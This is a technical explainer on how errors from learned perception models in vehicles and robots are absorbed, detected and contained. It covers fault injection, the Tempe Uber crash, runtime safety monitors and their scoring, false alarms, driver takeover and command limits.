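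Engineers who want to find persistent misses therefore need to test many different people and situations. If the detector always misses one person in every thousand, the factory would need to test about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such person. Testing a million frames of the same 100 people would give only about a 10 per cent chance.

How long failures last also helps developers decide which ones to fix. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026) studies SAM 3, a model that outlines and tracks objects in video. The paper focuses on failures that last at least a second, because shorter ones often resolve by themselves. That cutoff may be too long for a vehicle. In Ganiuly and colleagues' simulations, losing sight of the car ahead for more than 0.4 s delayed braking.

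### Combining sensors

A system can also combine measurements from several sensors taken at the same moment. Suppose the factory adds a second camera with its own detector. Each detector misses a person in 5 per cent of frames and reports a nonexistent person in one frame in a thousand, and their errors are independent. The effect depends on how the planning software combines them:

| Rule | Missed people | False alarms |
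|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 5% of frames | 1 frame in 1,000 |
| Brake if either detector reports a person | 0.25% of frames | 2 frames in 1,000 |
| Brake only if both do | 9.75% of frames | 1 frame in a million |

Neither rule reduces both kinds of error. With three detectors the software could take a majority vote, which does reduce both.

These figures are valid only if the detectors fail independently. Two cameras beside each other will both miss a worker hidden by a pallet, and two detectors trained on the same images may both fail to recognise someone crouching. Adding a different kind of sensor usually helps more than adding a second similar one, although even very different safeguards can fail together.

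### Feedback

Feedback can undo the effect of an error after it has ended, because the controller keeps comparing the machine's measured state with the intended one. Suppose the factory vehicle follows a line on the floor, and a learned model estimates its sideways distance from the line ten times a second. In each frame, the steering removes a fifth of the estimated distance. If x_k is the true distance at frame k and e_k is the model's error, then

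x_{k+1} = x_k − 0.2(x_k + e_k) = 0.8x_k − 0.2e_k

If the model's error never exceeds E, applying this equation repeatedly gives

|x_k| ≤ 0.8ᵏ|x_0| + E

The vehicle's distance from the line never exceeds the model's largest error plus a term that fades with time. If something knocks the vehicle 10 cm off the line and the model is accurate, feedback reduces the distance to about 1 cm in a second. A 10 cm model error in a single frame moves the vehicle 2 cm off the line, and less than 1 cm of that remains after four more frames. But if the model is always wrong by the same 10 cm, the vehicle settles 10 cm from the line, because feedback cannot correct a constant error in the measurement it relies on.

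Control engineers use a more general form of this bound, which they call *input-to-state stability*. Let x_k be the machine's deviation from its intended state. Then

‖x_k‖ ≤ β(‖x_0‖, k) + γ(largest ‖e_j‖ so far)

Here β depends on the initial deviation and shrinks to zero over time, while γ grows with the largest error and is zero if there are no errors. For the line-following vehicle, β is 0.8ᵏ|x_0| and γ is E.

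The bound makes a machine safe only if the deviation it allows fits into the available space. If the racks are 8 cm from the sides of the vehicle, a constant error of 10 cm causes a collision even though the steering is stable. A stable car may also swerve out of its lane before it returns to its path. So Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, propose calculating the largest distance between the actual and ideal paths over a fixed period and checking that it stays below a safe limit.

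Feedback can correct only errors that the system can measure. If a detector misses a crouching worker, the planning software receives no sign of the error and can't correct it. Where feedback does work, it can hide a developing fault, such as a wheel that pulls to one side.

### Late outputs

Delays can make a helpful correction harmful. If the line-following vehicle receives each estimate 0.8 s late, it keeps steering to correct a deviation that is already gone. With the same correction of a fifth per frame, the vehicle swings further from the line each time.

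How much a late output matters depends on the situation. The factory vehicle's late detection was dangerous only for someone who stepped out just beyond the stopping distance. Xu and colleagues also point out that a late result may have little effect when a machine is moving steadily but serious consequences when it needs large, rapid corrections during a manoeuvre.

The result also depends on what the controller does while it waits. Xu and colleagues describe two common choices, repeating the last command and sending zero. If the factory vehicle is already braking for a person, repeating the command keeps the brakes on, whereas sending zero would release them. If a person has just stepped out and the last command was to drive on, repeating it keeps the vehicle moving towards them. Neither choice is safe in every situation, so Xu and colleagues calculate how far a machine could stray under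 different patterns of late results, such as no more than three late in a row.

An output that is late enough amounts to a missed frame. *FaultGene* (2026) tests driving software on real computing hardware connected to a simulator, and counts a frame as dropped if it arrives later than the perception model can accept.

A tracker normally absorbs missed frames, but *ADPerf* (2025) describes a simulation in which the tracker helped turn a processing delay into a larger failure. The software dropped so many frames that the tracker deleted an obstacle after more than a second without a detection. When the obstacle reappeared, the tracker treated it as new and had no record of its earlier positions, so the software predicted its path badly. The predictions repeatedly failed to match what the sensors detected, which forced the software to keep replanning. Replanning takes a lot of computation,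 and the car stopped responding properly, or "froze".

### Actuator limits and spare distance

The physical limits of motors, brakes and steering reduce the damage an extreme command can do. Suppose the factory vehicle's steering can move it sideways by at most 3 cm per frame. If the model's estimate is wrong by 1 m in one frame, the controller commands a 20 cm correction, but the vehicle moves only 3 cm. The same limit also restricts corrections the vehicle needs. If a sloping floor pushes it sideways by more than 3 cm per frame, the steering cannot fully correct the drift, and the feedback bound no longer applies.

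Spare distance absorbs whatever the other mechanisms let through. If a person steps out 5 m ahead, the vehicle has 2 m to spare, which is enough for any one of these problems:

- The detector misses the first four frames, which costs 0.8 m.
- Its output arrives 0.3 s late, which costs 0.6 m.
- Dust on the floor reduces braking to 0.8 m/s², which costs 0.5 m.

Together they use up 1.9 m, leaving 10 cm. A fifth missed frame would then cause a collision, although the vehicle could normally tolerate ten. An engineer who tested each problem separately would conclude that the vehicle had plenty of room.

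The junction simulations by Nascimento and colleagues showed that errors can use up spare distance without making collisions significantly more common. One such type of error shifted the reported positions of other vehicles gradually in a straight line. Ganiuly and colleagues found that overestimating distances by 20 per cent delayed braking by half a second on average. In 19 per cent of those runs, the car was at some point less than a second from a collision at its current closing speed.

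### Injecting faults into driving software

Engineers can test how much error these mechanisms absorb together by deliberately corrupting values inside a running system, a method known as *fault injection*. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to two complete driving systems in simulation, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. Some faults flipped bits in a graphics processor. Others directly changed the output of part of the software, for instance by removing an obstacle or setting the throttle to its maximum.

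In 5,000 experiments with random faults, run over several weeks, the car never came within 1 m of the nearest obstacle ahead or moved more than 0.8 m from the centre of its lane, the two conditions that counted as a hazard. About 2 per cent of the single flipped bits changed the commands sent to the car, and it recovered every time. Another 7 per cent of the injections made the software crash or hang. Passive masking cannot deal with crashes and hangs, so a car needs a backup system.

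Jha and colleagues give three reasons why the random faults had so little effect. The software recalculated its commands many times a second, so a bad value was soon replaced. Kalman filters and a controller that smoothed the commands reduced the remaining error. Finally, at most moments in a drive, a fault is not dangerous.

Jha and colleagues then searched for the moments when a single fault would be dangerous. For each moment in three drives with Apollo, they used a statistical model to predict whether a fault would use up the car's spare distance, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. They selected 561 of about 295,000 combinations of fault and moment. In simulation, 460 of these caused a hazard, nearly always a collision with a pedestrian. The 460 faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 moments, typically when the software had just registered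 a pedestrian or the car had just started braking.

In one example, a car is travelling on a highway at 33.5 m/s when another vehicle moves into its lane, reducing its spare distance from 20 m to 2 m. A fault then briefly raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6. The car could have absorbed this fault a few seconds earlier, but now even full braking cannot prevent a collision. Random testing is unlikely to hit such a moment, so passing it is weak evidence that the system can cope when it has almost no room left.

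Longer faults were harder to absorb. In one run, the throttle command was wrong for 30 consecutive frames, about four seconds, and the car then braked to correct its speed. In another run with the same number of bad frames, the fault came too late in the drive for the car to stop in time.

The results also show the value of combining sensors. None of the faults selected by the search corrupted the camera's own classification of an object, but 15 per cent corrupted the classification that the software produced from all the sensors together. Other sensors could compensate for a camera error, but nothing downstream could easily replace the combined result. DriveAV was also less vulnerable than Apollo when an obstacle vanished from the software's output, partly because it had a separate neural network that detected drivable space.

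These experiments probably understate some dangers. No vehicle followed the car in any of the six driving scenarios, so needless braking could not cause a rear-end collision. Most of the faults also imitated hardware or software failures lasting a single frame, whereas a learned model can make the same mistake for as long as a person remains in view.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when it was travelling at 44 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published a detailed account of what the software did in those seconds. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes this sequence:

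| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
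| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Her past positions would still have shown that she was moving steadily across the road, and a tracker normally uses such a history to make up for inconsistent detections. But each time the classification changed, this software discarded the history when predicting her path. It then assumed that she was standing still or, once it had classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, that she was travelling along her lane.

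The lost time mattered because the software limited braking to 7 m/s², although the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. At 2.6 s before impact, the car was about 50 m from the point of impact and needed about 28 m to stop at 7 m/s², plus some distance for the braking to build up. At 1.2 s before impact, when the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 m away and needed about 27 m.

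The software then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do in an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software still calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limit. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so 0.2 s before impact it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph immediately before it hit her.

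The delay was meant to filter out false alarms, much like a tracker that waits for several detections. This is reasonable if the system has time to spare or something else will act in the meantime. Here only the operator could act, and she had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. The NTSB gave her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

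Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the classification changes and to brake as hard as its limit allows even when it cannot avoid a collision.

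### End-to-end models

The driving systems in Tempe and in Jha and colleagues' experiments detected objects, tracked them, predicted their movements and planned a path in separate stages. An *end-to-end* model turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands. It may have no object tracker to smooth out detection errors, and no separate planner that can produce the same path despite a mistake about a distant car. The vehicle's inertia, actuator limits and spare distance still help, and the model may learn to use earlier frames, but engineers cannot assume that it filters errors as the separate stages do.

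Research on this question is at an early stage. *Argus* (2025) presents a method for making end-to-end driving systems more resilient and describes it as the first known attempt to do so for the system as a whole.

*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence from tests that injected random bit errors into robot-style agents. In these agents, a language model (the planner) divides a task into smaller ones, and a smaller model (the controller) chooses each movement. The main tests used an agent that collects and makes objects in the video game Minecraft. Both models worked well when no more than about one bit in 10 million was wrong. At higher error rates, up to one bit in a thousand, the controller held up much better than the planner.

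Xie and colleagues attribute the planner's weakness to unusually large values inside the language model, which make its calculations sensitive to errors. Timing may also contribute. The controller chooses a new action at every step, so it can correct a bad one quickly. The agent may follow a bad instruction from the planner for up to 600 steps before it gets another.

Vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions directly into robot movements, have been compared to the planner. This suggests that such models may be fragile too, but the comparison is based on their structure and the errors were computing faults, so it is little evidence of how well they cope with ordinary mistakes in perception.

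How often the model receives a new image may matter as much as the number of stages. Some robot models output a series of movements at once, and the robot carries out several of them before the model runs again. If the factory vehicle worked this way and each output controlled it for two seconds, a false detection in a single frame would be enough to stop it. After a single missed detection, it would travel another 4 m, leaving too little room to stop before hitting a person who had stepped out 5 m ahead.

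## Detecting dangerous errors during operation

Inertia, filtering and spare distance do little against a persistent error. If the factory detector misses a crouching worker in every frame, something else on board has to detect the danger and start braking while there is still room to stop. A dangerous error is tolerable if a monitor catches it that early, but a later alarm can only make the collision less severe.

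### The timing condition

Let t_detect be the time from the start of an error to the alarm, and t_respond the time from the alarm until the response takes effect. If harm becomes unavoidable t_limit seconds after the error starts, the system avoids it only when

t_detect + t_respond < t_limit

Suppose the factory vehicle's detector misses a stationary person who comes into view 5 m ahead. Braking from 2 m/s takes 2 m, so the brakes must come on within the next 3 m, or 1.5 s. The vehicle takes 0.5 s to react to an alarm, which leaves 1 s for a monitor to raise it. If the person comes into view 3.5 m ahead, the monitor has only 0.25 s, or about two frames.

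*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) calls the available time the *fault tolerant time interval* and measures it from the fault to the earliest possible failure if no safeguard acts. With a person 5 m ahead, the vehicle would hit them after 2.5 s if it did not brake. It needs 2.5 s to react and stop, but it still has a second to detect the fault, because a braking vehicle takes longer to cover the same distance. Subtracting the stopping time from the interval would leave no time for detection. For a moving machine, the last moment at which braking still works is therefore a better deadline than the moment of impact.

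The condition applies to slow processes too. An artificial pancreas measures blood sugar and doses insulin automatically, and insulin keeps working long after the injection. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) scores a monitor by the time between its alert and the hazard, which is the time available for corrective action.

An alarm can come just too late to prevent a collision. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,000 runs in which a small car met crossing traffic. Of these, 309 ended in a collision that braking could still have prevented after the first moment. They counted a warning as usable if it came at least 0.1 s before the last chance to brake. Together, fifteen detectors based on distance and speed gave a usable warning in 146 of the 309 runs. A new signal, which measures how difficult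 it is for the car's planning software to satisfy its safety constraints, did so in 213. Combining this signal with the detectors raised the total to 231.

In the other 78 cases an alarm went off, typically 0.05 s after the deadline. A test that counted any alarm, however late, would have scored all 309 collisions as detected. Chahine and colleagues also reran the 85 cases in which only the new signal was in time, this time braking fully at the alarm, and the car avoided 82 of the collisions. Delaying the sensor readings by 0.1 s raised the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 969. The car's controller was not a learned model, so these results are about timing rather than how learned models fail.

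*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify a response and a deadline for every condition they monitor. For the factory vehicle, the deadline would have to vary with the distance at which a person might appear.

### Three kinds of monitor

An onboard monitor has no ground truth to compare with the detector's output, so it must rely on indirect signs of error. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists disagreement with another sensor, conflict with known facts such as the laws of motion, inconsistency between frames, and unusual activity inside the network.

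*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* sorts monitors by the kind of threat they look for:

- An *operational design domain monitor* checks whether the system is within the conditions for which its designers intended it. It usually applies fixed rules to readings from other sensors. In the factory, it might stop the vehicle when the lights are off.
- An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks whether the input resembles the training data. It might reject an image much darker than any the detector was trained on.
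- An *out-of-model-scope monitor* looks for signs that this particular model is failing, either in its internal values or in its output. It might raise an alarm when a person vanishes between two frames.

Monitors of the first two kinds can reject an input before the model processes it, while an out-of-model-scope monitor can do so only after the model has at least partly processed it. Many published "out-of-distribution" methods read the model's internal values, so the paper argues that they are out-of-model-scope monitors. An alarm from such a method doesn't show whether the image was strange or the model misread a normal one.

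A model's internal values can reveal problems that its input and output do not. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a failure in which the image looks normal and the model gives a confident answer, but the internal features its good answers depend on are missing. The paper proposes a monitor that discards the answer in such cases.

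All three kinds of check could miss the crouching worker. The factory is operating normally, and one person beside a pallet hardly changes the overall look of the image. If the detector never reports the worker, there is no interrupted track or low-confidence detection to flag.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

It is tempting to treat an unfamiliar input as a sign of a wrong output, but either can occur without the other. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

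D_f = {x : f(x) is correct}

A perfect safety monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others. The set depends on the model, so two networks trained on the same images may need different monitors.

One image classifier was 93.7 per cent accurate on ordinary test images and still 80.4 per cent accurate when the images were moderately brightened. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The same network also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on, so errors can occur even on the most familiar images.

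Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by using labels that recorded which images were unusual. In 18 tests, the unusual images showed kinds of object that the classifier had never learned. In most of these tests, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on ordinary images. The detector did worse when the unusual images were altered versions of familiar ones.

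The share of errors that an out-of-distribution detector misses depends on how common unusual images are. Suppose 1 image in 100 shows something entirely new, and the model gets all of these images wrong, along with 6 per cent of ordinary ones. The model then makes about seven errors per 100 images, and a perfect detector catches only the one on the new image.

The model's own confidence is not a reliable way to detect errors. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of the pictures, a network gave some digit a probability of at least 95 per cent.

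Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the same methods from the opposite direction. They want to identify unfamiliar inputs, and they object that a model can also be uncertain about familiar ones. Larger models and more data did not remove this problem. However, engineers may want a safety monitor to reject a familiar image when the model is rightly uncertain about it. Guérin and colleagues therefore propose judging monitors by the errors they catch.

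Rejecting unfamiliar inputs can still be reasonable even when the model might handle them. The factory's tests provide little evidence of how the detector performs in conditions they did not include, so continuing to drive in those conditions means relying on luck. How readily the system should reject such inputs depends on the consequences of a rejection.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

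Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that make the trade-off explicit. Let S be a score for how safely events unfold after the model processes an input, and M a score for how well the machine then gets on with its job. The subscript f means the model alone, f+m the model with a monitor, and * a perfect model. Averaged over all inputs,

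- *safety gain* is SG = average of (S_{f+m} − S_f);
- *residual hazard* is RH = average of (S_* − S_{f+m});
- *availability cost* is AC = average of (M_f − M_{f+m}).

Adding the first two makes the monitored score cancel out:

SG + RH = average of (S_* − S_f)

The right-hand side is the hazard of the model without a monitor, so any hazard the monitor does not remove remains as residual hazard.

In the simplest version, each output is either hazardous or harmless, and the monitor either accepts or rejects it. SG is the fraction of all outputs that are hazardous and rejected, RH is the fraction that are hazardous and accepted, and AC is the fraction that are harmless and rejected.

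The result depends heavily on which errors count as dangerous. Suppose the factory detector produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, including 5 that are dangerous. Monitor A catches 40 errors, including only 1 dangerous one. Monitor B catches 10 errors, including 4 dangerous ones. Assume that neither monitor rejects a correct output.

| What counts as hazardous | Monitor | Hazard without monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
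|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error | A | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Every error | B | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Dangerous errors only | A | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.039 |
| Dangerous errors only | B | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

A has four times B's safety gain when all errors are counted, but a quarter of B's when only dangerous errors are counted. B also causes fewer needless stops, because A rejects 39 harmless errors. The factory should prefer B, although five dangerous errors are too few to rule out luck. Diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that checks find, is also higher for B, at 80 per cent compared with 20 per cent for A.

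Real monitors show a similar contrast. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* reports tests of several monitors on a detector that finds objects in road images. When every missed object counted, a neural-network monitor had a safety gain of only 0.033 and a residual hazard of 0.442. When only a missed car directly ahead counted, it removed 0.0048 of a total hazard of about 0.0057, but its availability cost was 0.77, meaning it needlessly rejected about three-quarters of the images. The paper's own monitor, which learns readable rules about weather and lighting, had an availability cost of only 0.03 but caught none of the missed cars directly ahead.

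These figures may be unreliable. All the monitors watched the same detector, so safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for each monitor. When all misses are counted, the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475, which suggests that the monitors were not scored on the same images. The hazardous misses also came from only about a dozen images. Even so, all four trained monitors had a lower safety gain across all misses than a monitor that raised alarms at random, although they also raised fewer false alarms. A random monitor is therefore a useful baseline.

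Scoring whole journeys can also change how good a monitor appears. Guerin and colleagues simulated 53 drives in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while various faults corrupted the camera images. A monitor stopped the car if an image had too little contrast or if detections were inconsistent between frames. Scored frame by frame, the monitor appeared to work well, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Without the monitor, accidents occurred in 15 per cent of the drives. The monitor prevented only half of these accidents, and the car lost 80 per cent of its driving time.

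That loss is partly due to the scoring. A drive ended as soon as the car braked, so one early false alarm removed all the remaining frames. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so alarms that would have been too late for a real car still counted as successes.

### The runway experiment

The three kinds of monitor can work together, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests them on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test set contains 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network's output for an image counts as an error if it misses the runway, reports a false one or places the bounding box too inaccurately.

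An image has to pass three monitors in turn. The operational design domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and tilt with the permitted approach. The out-of-distribution monitor measures four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and rejects images with extreme values. The out-of-model-scope monitor compares values from the network's last layer with the ranges recorded for correct detections during training.

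The last column of the table, derived from the published figures, gives the expected safety gain of a monitor that rejects the same number of images at random.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Operational design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
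| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images that caused errors and reduced availability by about 0.3. They also rejected 39 per cent of the images that the network got right, so the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. The out-of-model-scope monitor was the most selective, with nearly twice the gain of random rejection, while the other two were barely better than chance at picking out errors.

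That comparison slightly undervalues the operational design domain monitor, which is meant to enforce the limits of the design whether or not the network is right. The paper concludes that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

A second experiment altered the same test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. The out-of-distribution monitor left no residual hazard in 6 of the 15 sets, but its safety gain and availability cost in those sets add up to 1 or almost 1, which means that it rejected practically every image. With the weakest noise, the network was still right on 68 per cent of the images, and the monitor discarded nearly all of them. Rejecting nearly every image protects an aircraft only if the aircraft can land safely without the camera. The monitor was much less effective against medium-strength frosted-glass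 blur, where it removed only 0.060 of a hazard of 0.386.

The out-of-model-scope monitor and the network both did worst with the strongest noise, when the network was wrong on 82 per cent of the images and the monitor caught about one error in 17. The paper suggests that a monitor that depends on the network's internal values is sensitive to the same disturbances as the network, and it recommends filtering out clearly abnormal images first.

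### False alarms that cause harm

The simple version of the three measures treats a false alarm only as lost availability. This assumes that the response to an alarm is always safe, which was not true for the factory vehicle with a tow truck close behind. In their survey of such monitors, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues make the same point about emergency braking on a motorway.

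Guerin and colleagues give an example in which no fallback action is guaranteed to be safe. A drone that has lost track of its position must land in a city, and a model looks for areas without roads or buildings. A monitor checks each area at higher resolution. If it rejects all of them, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed 80 per cent of the hazard as measured by the unsafe areas it rejected, but only about a third as measured by where the drone would come down. Wrongly rejecting a good area can send the drone onto a road, so the monitor can sometimes reduce safety.

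Engineers can estimate how many false alarms a system can afford. Suppose the factory detector makes a dangerous error in 1 approach in 1,000, and a monitor catches all of these errors in time. Suppose also that 1 needless stop in 100 makes a tow truck hit the vehicle and causes an equally bad injury. The monitor then prevents more injuries than it causes as long as it raises false alarms in fewer than about 10 per cent of the other approaches, since

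0.001 / (0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.10

A monitor must raise fewer false alarms if its detector makes fewer dangerous errors. If those errors were ten times rarer, the limit on false alarms would be 1 per cent.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derive a similar limit for simulated robot arms that stop and restart the task after an alarm. Even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs. Real monitors met conventional standards for accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms was better than ignoring them in none of 15 comparisons. That assessment counted lost time and restarts, not injuries, so many more false alarms might be justified for a machine that could hurt someone.

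An alarm's value also depends on what the machine can do in response. In one set of 66 failed runs, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked for a moment from which the robot still had a good chance of success. They found such a moment in 14 runs if the robot could only carry on, and in 34 if it could also perform a short recovery movement.

Stopping can work very well when the main danger is that the machine keeps moving. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) includes a robot task in which 46 per cent of the runs with a fault left the permitted workspace. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 11 per cent. The robot rarely finished the task anyway, and stopping hardly changed how often it did. Some runs were still unsafe, and a safe response does not help if the alarm is late or never comes.

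### Blind spots shared with the model

A monitor is least useful when it fails on the same inputs as the model. If the factory builds a monitor from the detector's training images, and those images contain no crouching people, the monitor has no examples from which to learn that the detector has trouble with them.

Ferreira and colleagues see advantages in having a separate team design the monitor, since people with different expertise are less likely to build in the same bias. A separate network is not enough by itself, because it may learn different features from the same images and accept an input on which the detector fails, or reject one that the detector handles well.

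Checks that use other sensors are more independent. The survey describes monitors that check a camera model against a laser scanner or a second camera. These work well for checking an object's position and shape, but not for checking what the object is. The factory's scanner can detect an obstacle without identifying it, which is enough for a slow vehicle that stops for everything, but a car that braked hard for every object its laser detected would be unusable in traffic.

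An extra sensor also has to cover the right area. In a test scenario in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), a car's camera software missed a deer, and a monitor that compared the sensors raised an alarm 7.19 s before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s, so firm braking could have stopped it in about two seconds. The alarm then cleared briefly because the deer had left the radar's field of view, and the monitor had no other sensor that could reveal the camera's error. A system that cancelled its response as soon as the alarm cleared might have started moving again.

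Monitors can also fail for more ordinary reasons. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists out-of-date information, badly chosen thresholds, interrupted services and too many alerts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that use AI, warns that a shared failure of sensing or timing can defeat both the check on a command and the planned response. It recommends testing safeguards together as well as one at a time.

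### Handing control to a person

Many systems respond to an alarm by asking a person to take over. This is appealing because people did not learn from the model's training data and can make sense of situations that no designer anticipated. For example, a driver who looks up can recognize a deer without radar.

In some early tests, alerts also seemed to come early enough for a driver to react. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) describes fault-injection tests on openpilot, a free driver-assistance system. The average time between an alert and a hazard ranged from 2.71 to 6.08 s, while drivers take about 1.8 s on average to react to a visual warning.

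A slow driver may get a late alert, so comparing average alert and reaction times is not enough. Reacting to a warning is also only part of taking over, and someone who grabs the wheel quickly may still steer badly. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) points out that the driver must notice the request, understand it, look at the road, choose an action, carry it out and steady the car.

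The time drivers take to resume control varies widely. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 m in the shorter time and 800 m in the longer. These takeovers were not urgent, so drivers would probably be faster in an emergency. A review of 129 experiments found that takeover time also depends on how much time drivers have to respond, what else they are doing and how the car alerts them.

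A better system can make the driver's job harder. If the car rarely needs help, the driver has little to do, and long, monotonous supervision causes sleepiness and reduces readiness. The operator in the Tempe crash had been distracted by a phone. If the monitor raises many false alarms, the driver may stop taking requests to take over seriously. Alerts that adapt to the driver's mental state have improved takeovers, according to research cited in *When Context Dominates* (2026), but they do not remove the delay.

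A person can reasonably take over when the system has a minute's warning, for example because it is approaching the edge of its operational design domain. If there is only a second or two, the machine has to respond by itself. Ferreira and colleagues likewise call it hazardous to hand control to a driver when the situation requires a fast reaction.

The factory vehicle has no driver, and a supervisor watching several vehicles on a screen could not reliably respond within the one second available when a person is 5 m ahead. The vehicle should therefore brake before calling the supervisor. The supervisor can then take as long as needed to find out why it stopped, check that nobody is beside the pallet, and decide whether it may continue.

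## Containing errors with limits, backup controllers and safe stops

An alarm prevents harm only if it changes what the machine does. Designers can limit every command in advance, correct unsafe commands as they arise, hand control to a simpler controller, or stop the machine. A fixed limit works without detecting anything. The other three are forms of *containment*, in which a safeguard detects an error or an approaching hazard and acts to limit the consequences. The controller or manoeuvre that takes over from the model is the *fallback*.

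### The last moment to brake

The factory vehicle needs a rule for when the laser scanner must override the detector. The safeguard runs once per control cycle, so a person may cross the boundary just after one check, and the vehicle then travels for a full cycle before the next. With speed v, reaction time t, cycle time T and deceleration a, the safeguard has to act while the gap is still at least

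d = v(t + T) + v²/2a = 2 × (0.5 + 0.1) + 4/2 = 3.2 m

The scanner triggers at 3.5 m, which leaves 30 cm for measurement error. If it overestimates the distance by 20 cm, the vehicle still stops 10 cm short of the person. The earlier calculations, which left half a metre to spare, assumed that the scanner reacted at exactly 3.5 m.

Old data can use up this allowance as easily as inaccurate data can. *Physical AI* points out that the machine and its surroundings keep changing while the software computes. At 2 m/s, a scanner reading 0.15 s old is wrong by 0.3 m, the whole allowance.

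The rule also assumes good braking and a person who stands still. On a dusty floor, where the vehicle brakes at only 0.8 m/s², it needs 3.7 m to stop and would hit the person at about 0.6 m/s. With good braking, a person walking towards the vehicle at 1 m/s still covers 2.6 m before it stops, which raises the necessary gap to 5.8 m.

### Limits on commands

The simplest safeguard limits what any command from the model can do. Suppose the factory caps the vehicle's speed at 1.2 m/s. The vehicle then needs 1.44 m to stop, including the extra cycle, and a person walking towards it covers 1.8 m in that time. The total is 3.24 m, so the scanner now protects this person too. If the scanner fails as well, an impact at 1.2 m/s has about a third of the energy of one at 2 m/s.

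The limit applies even when the aisle is empty, so a 60 m delivery takes 50 s instead of 30 s. A limit can also block a command that the machine needs, such as the harder braking that Uber's cap prevented in Tempe.

### Changing a command as little as possible

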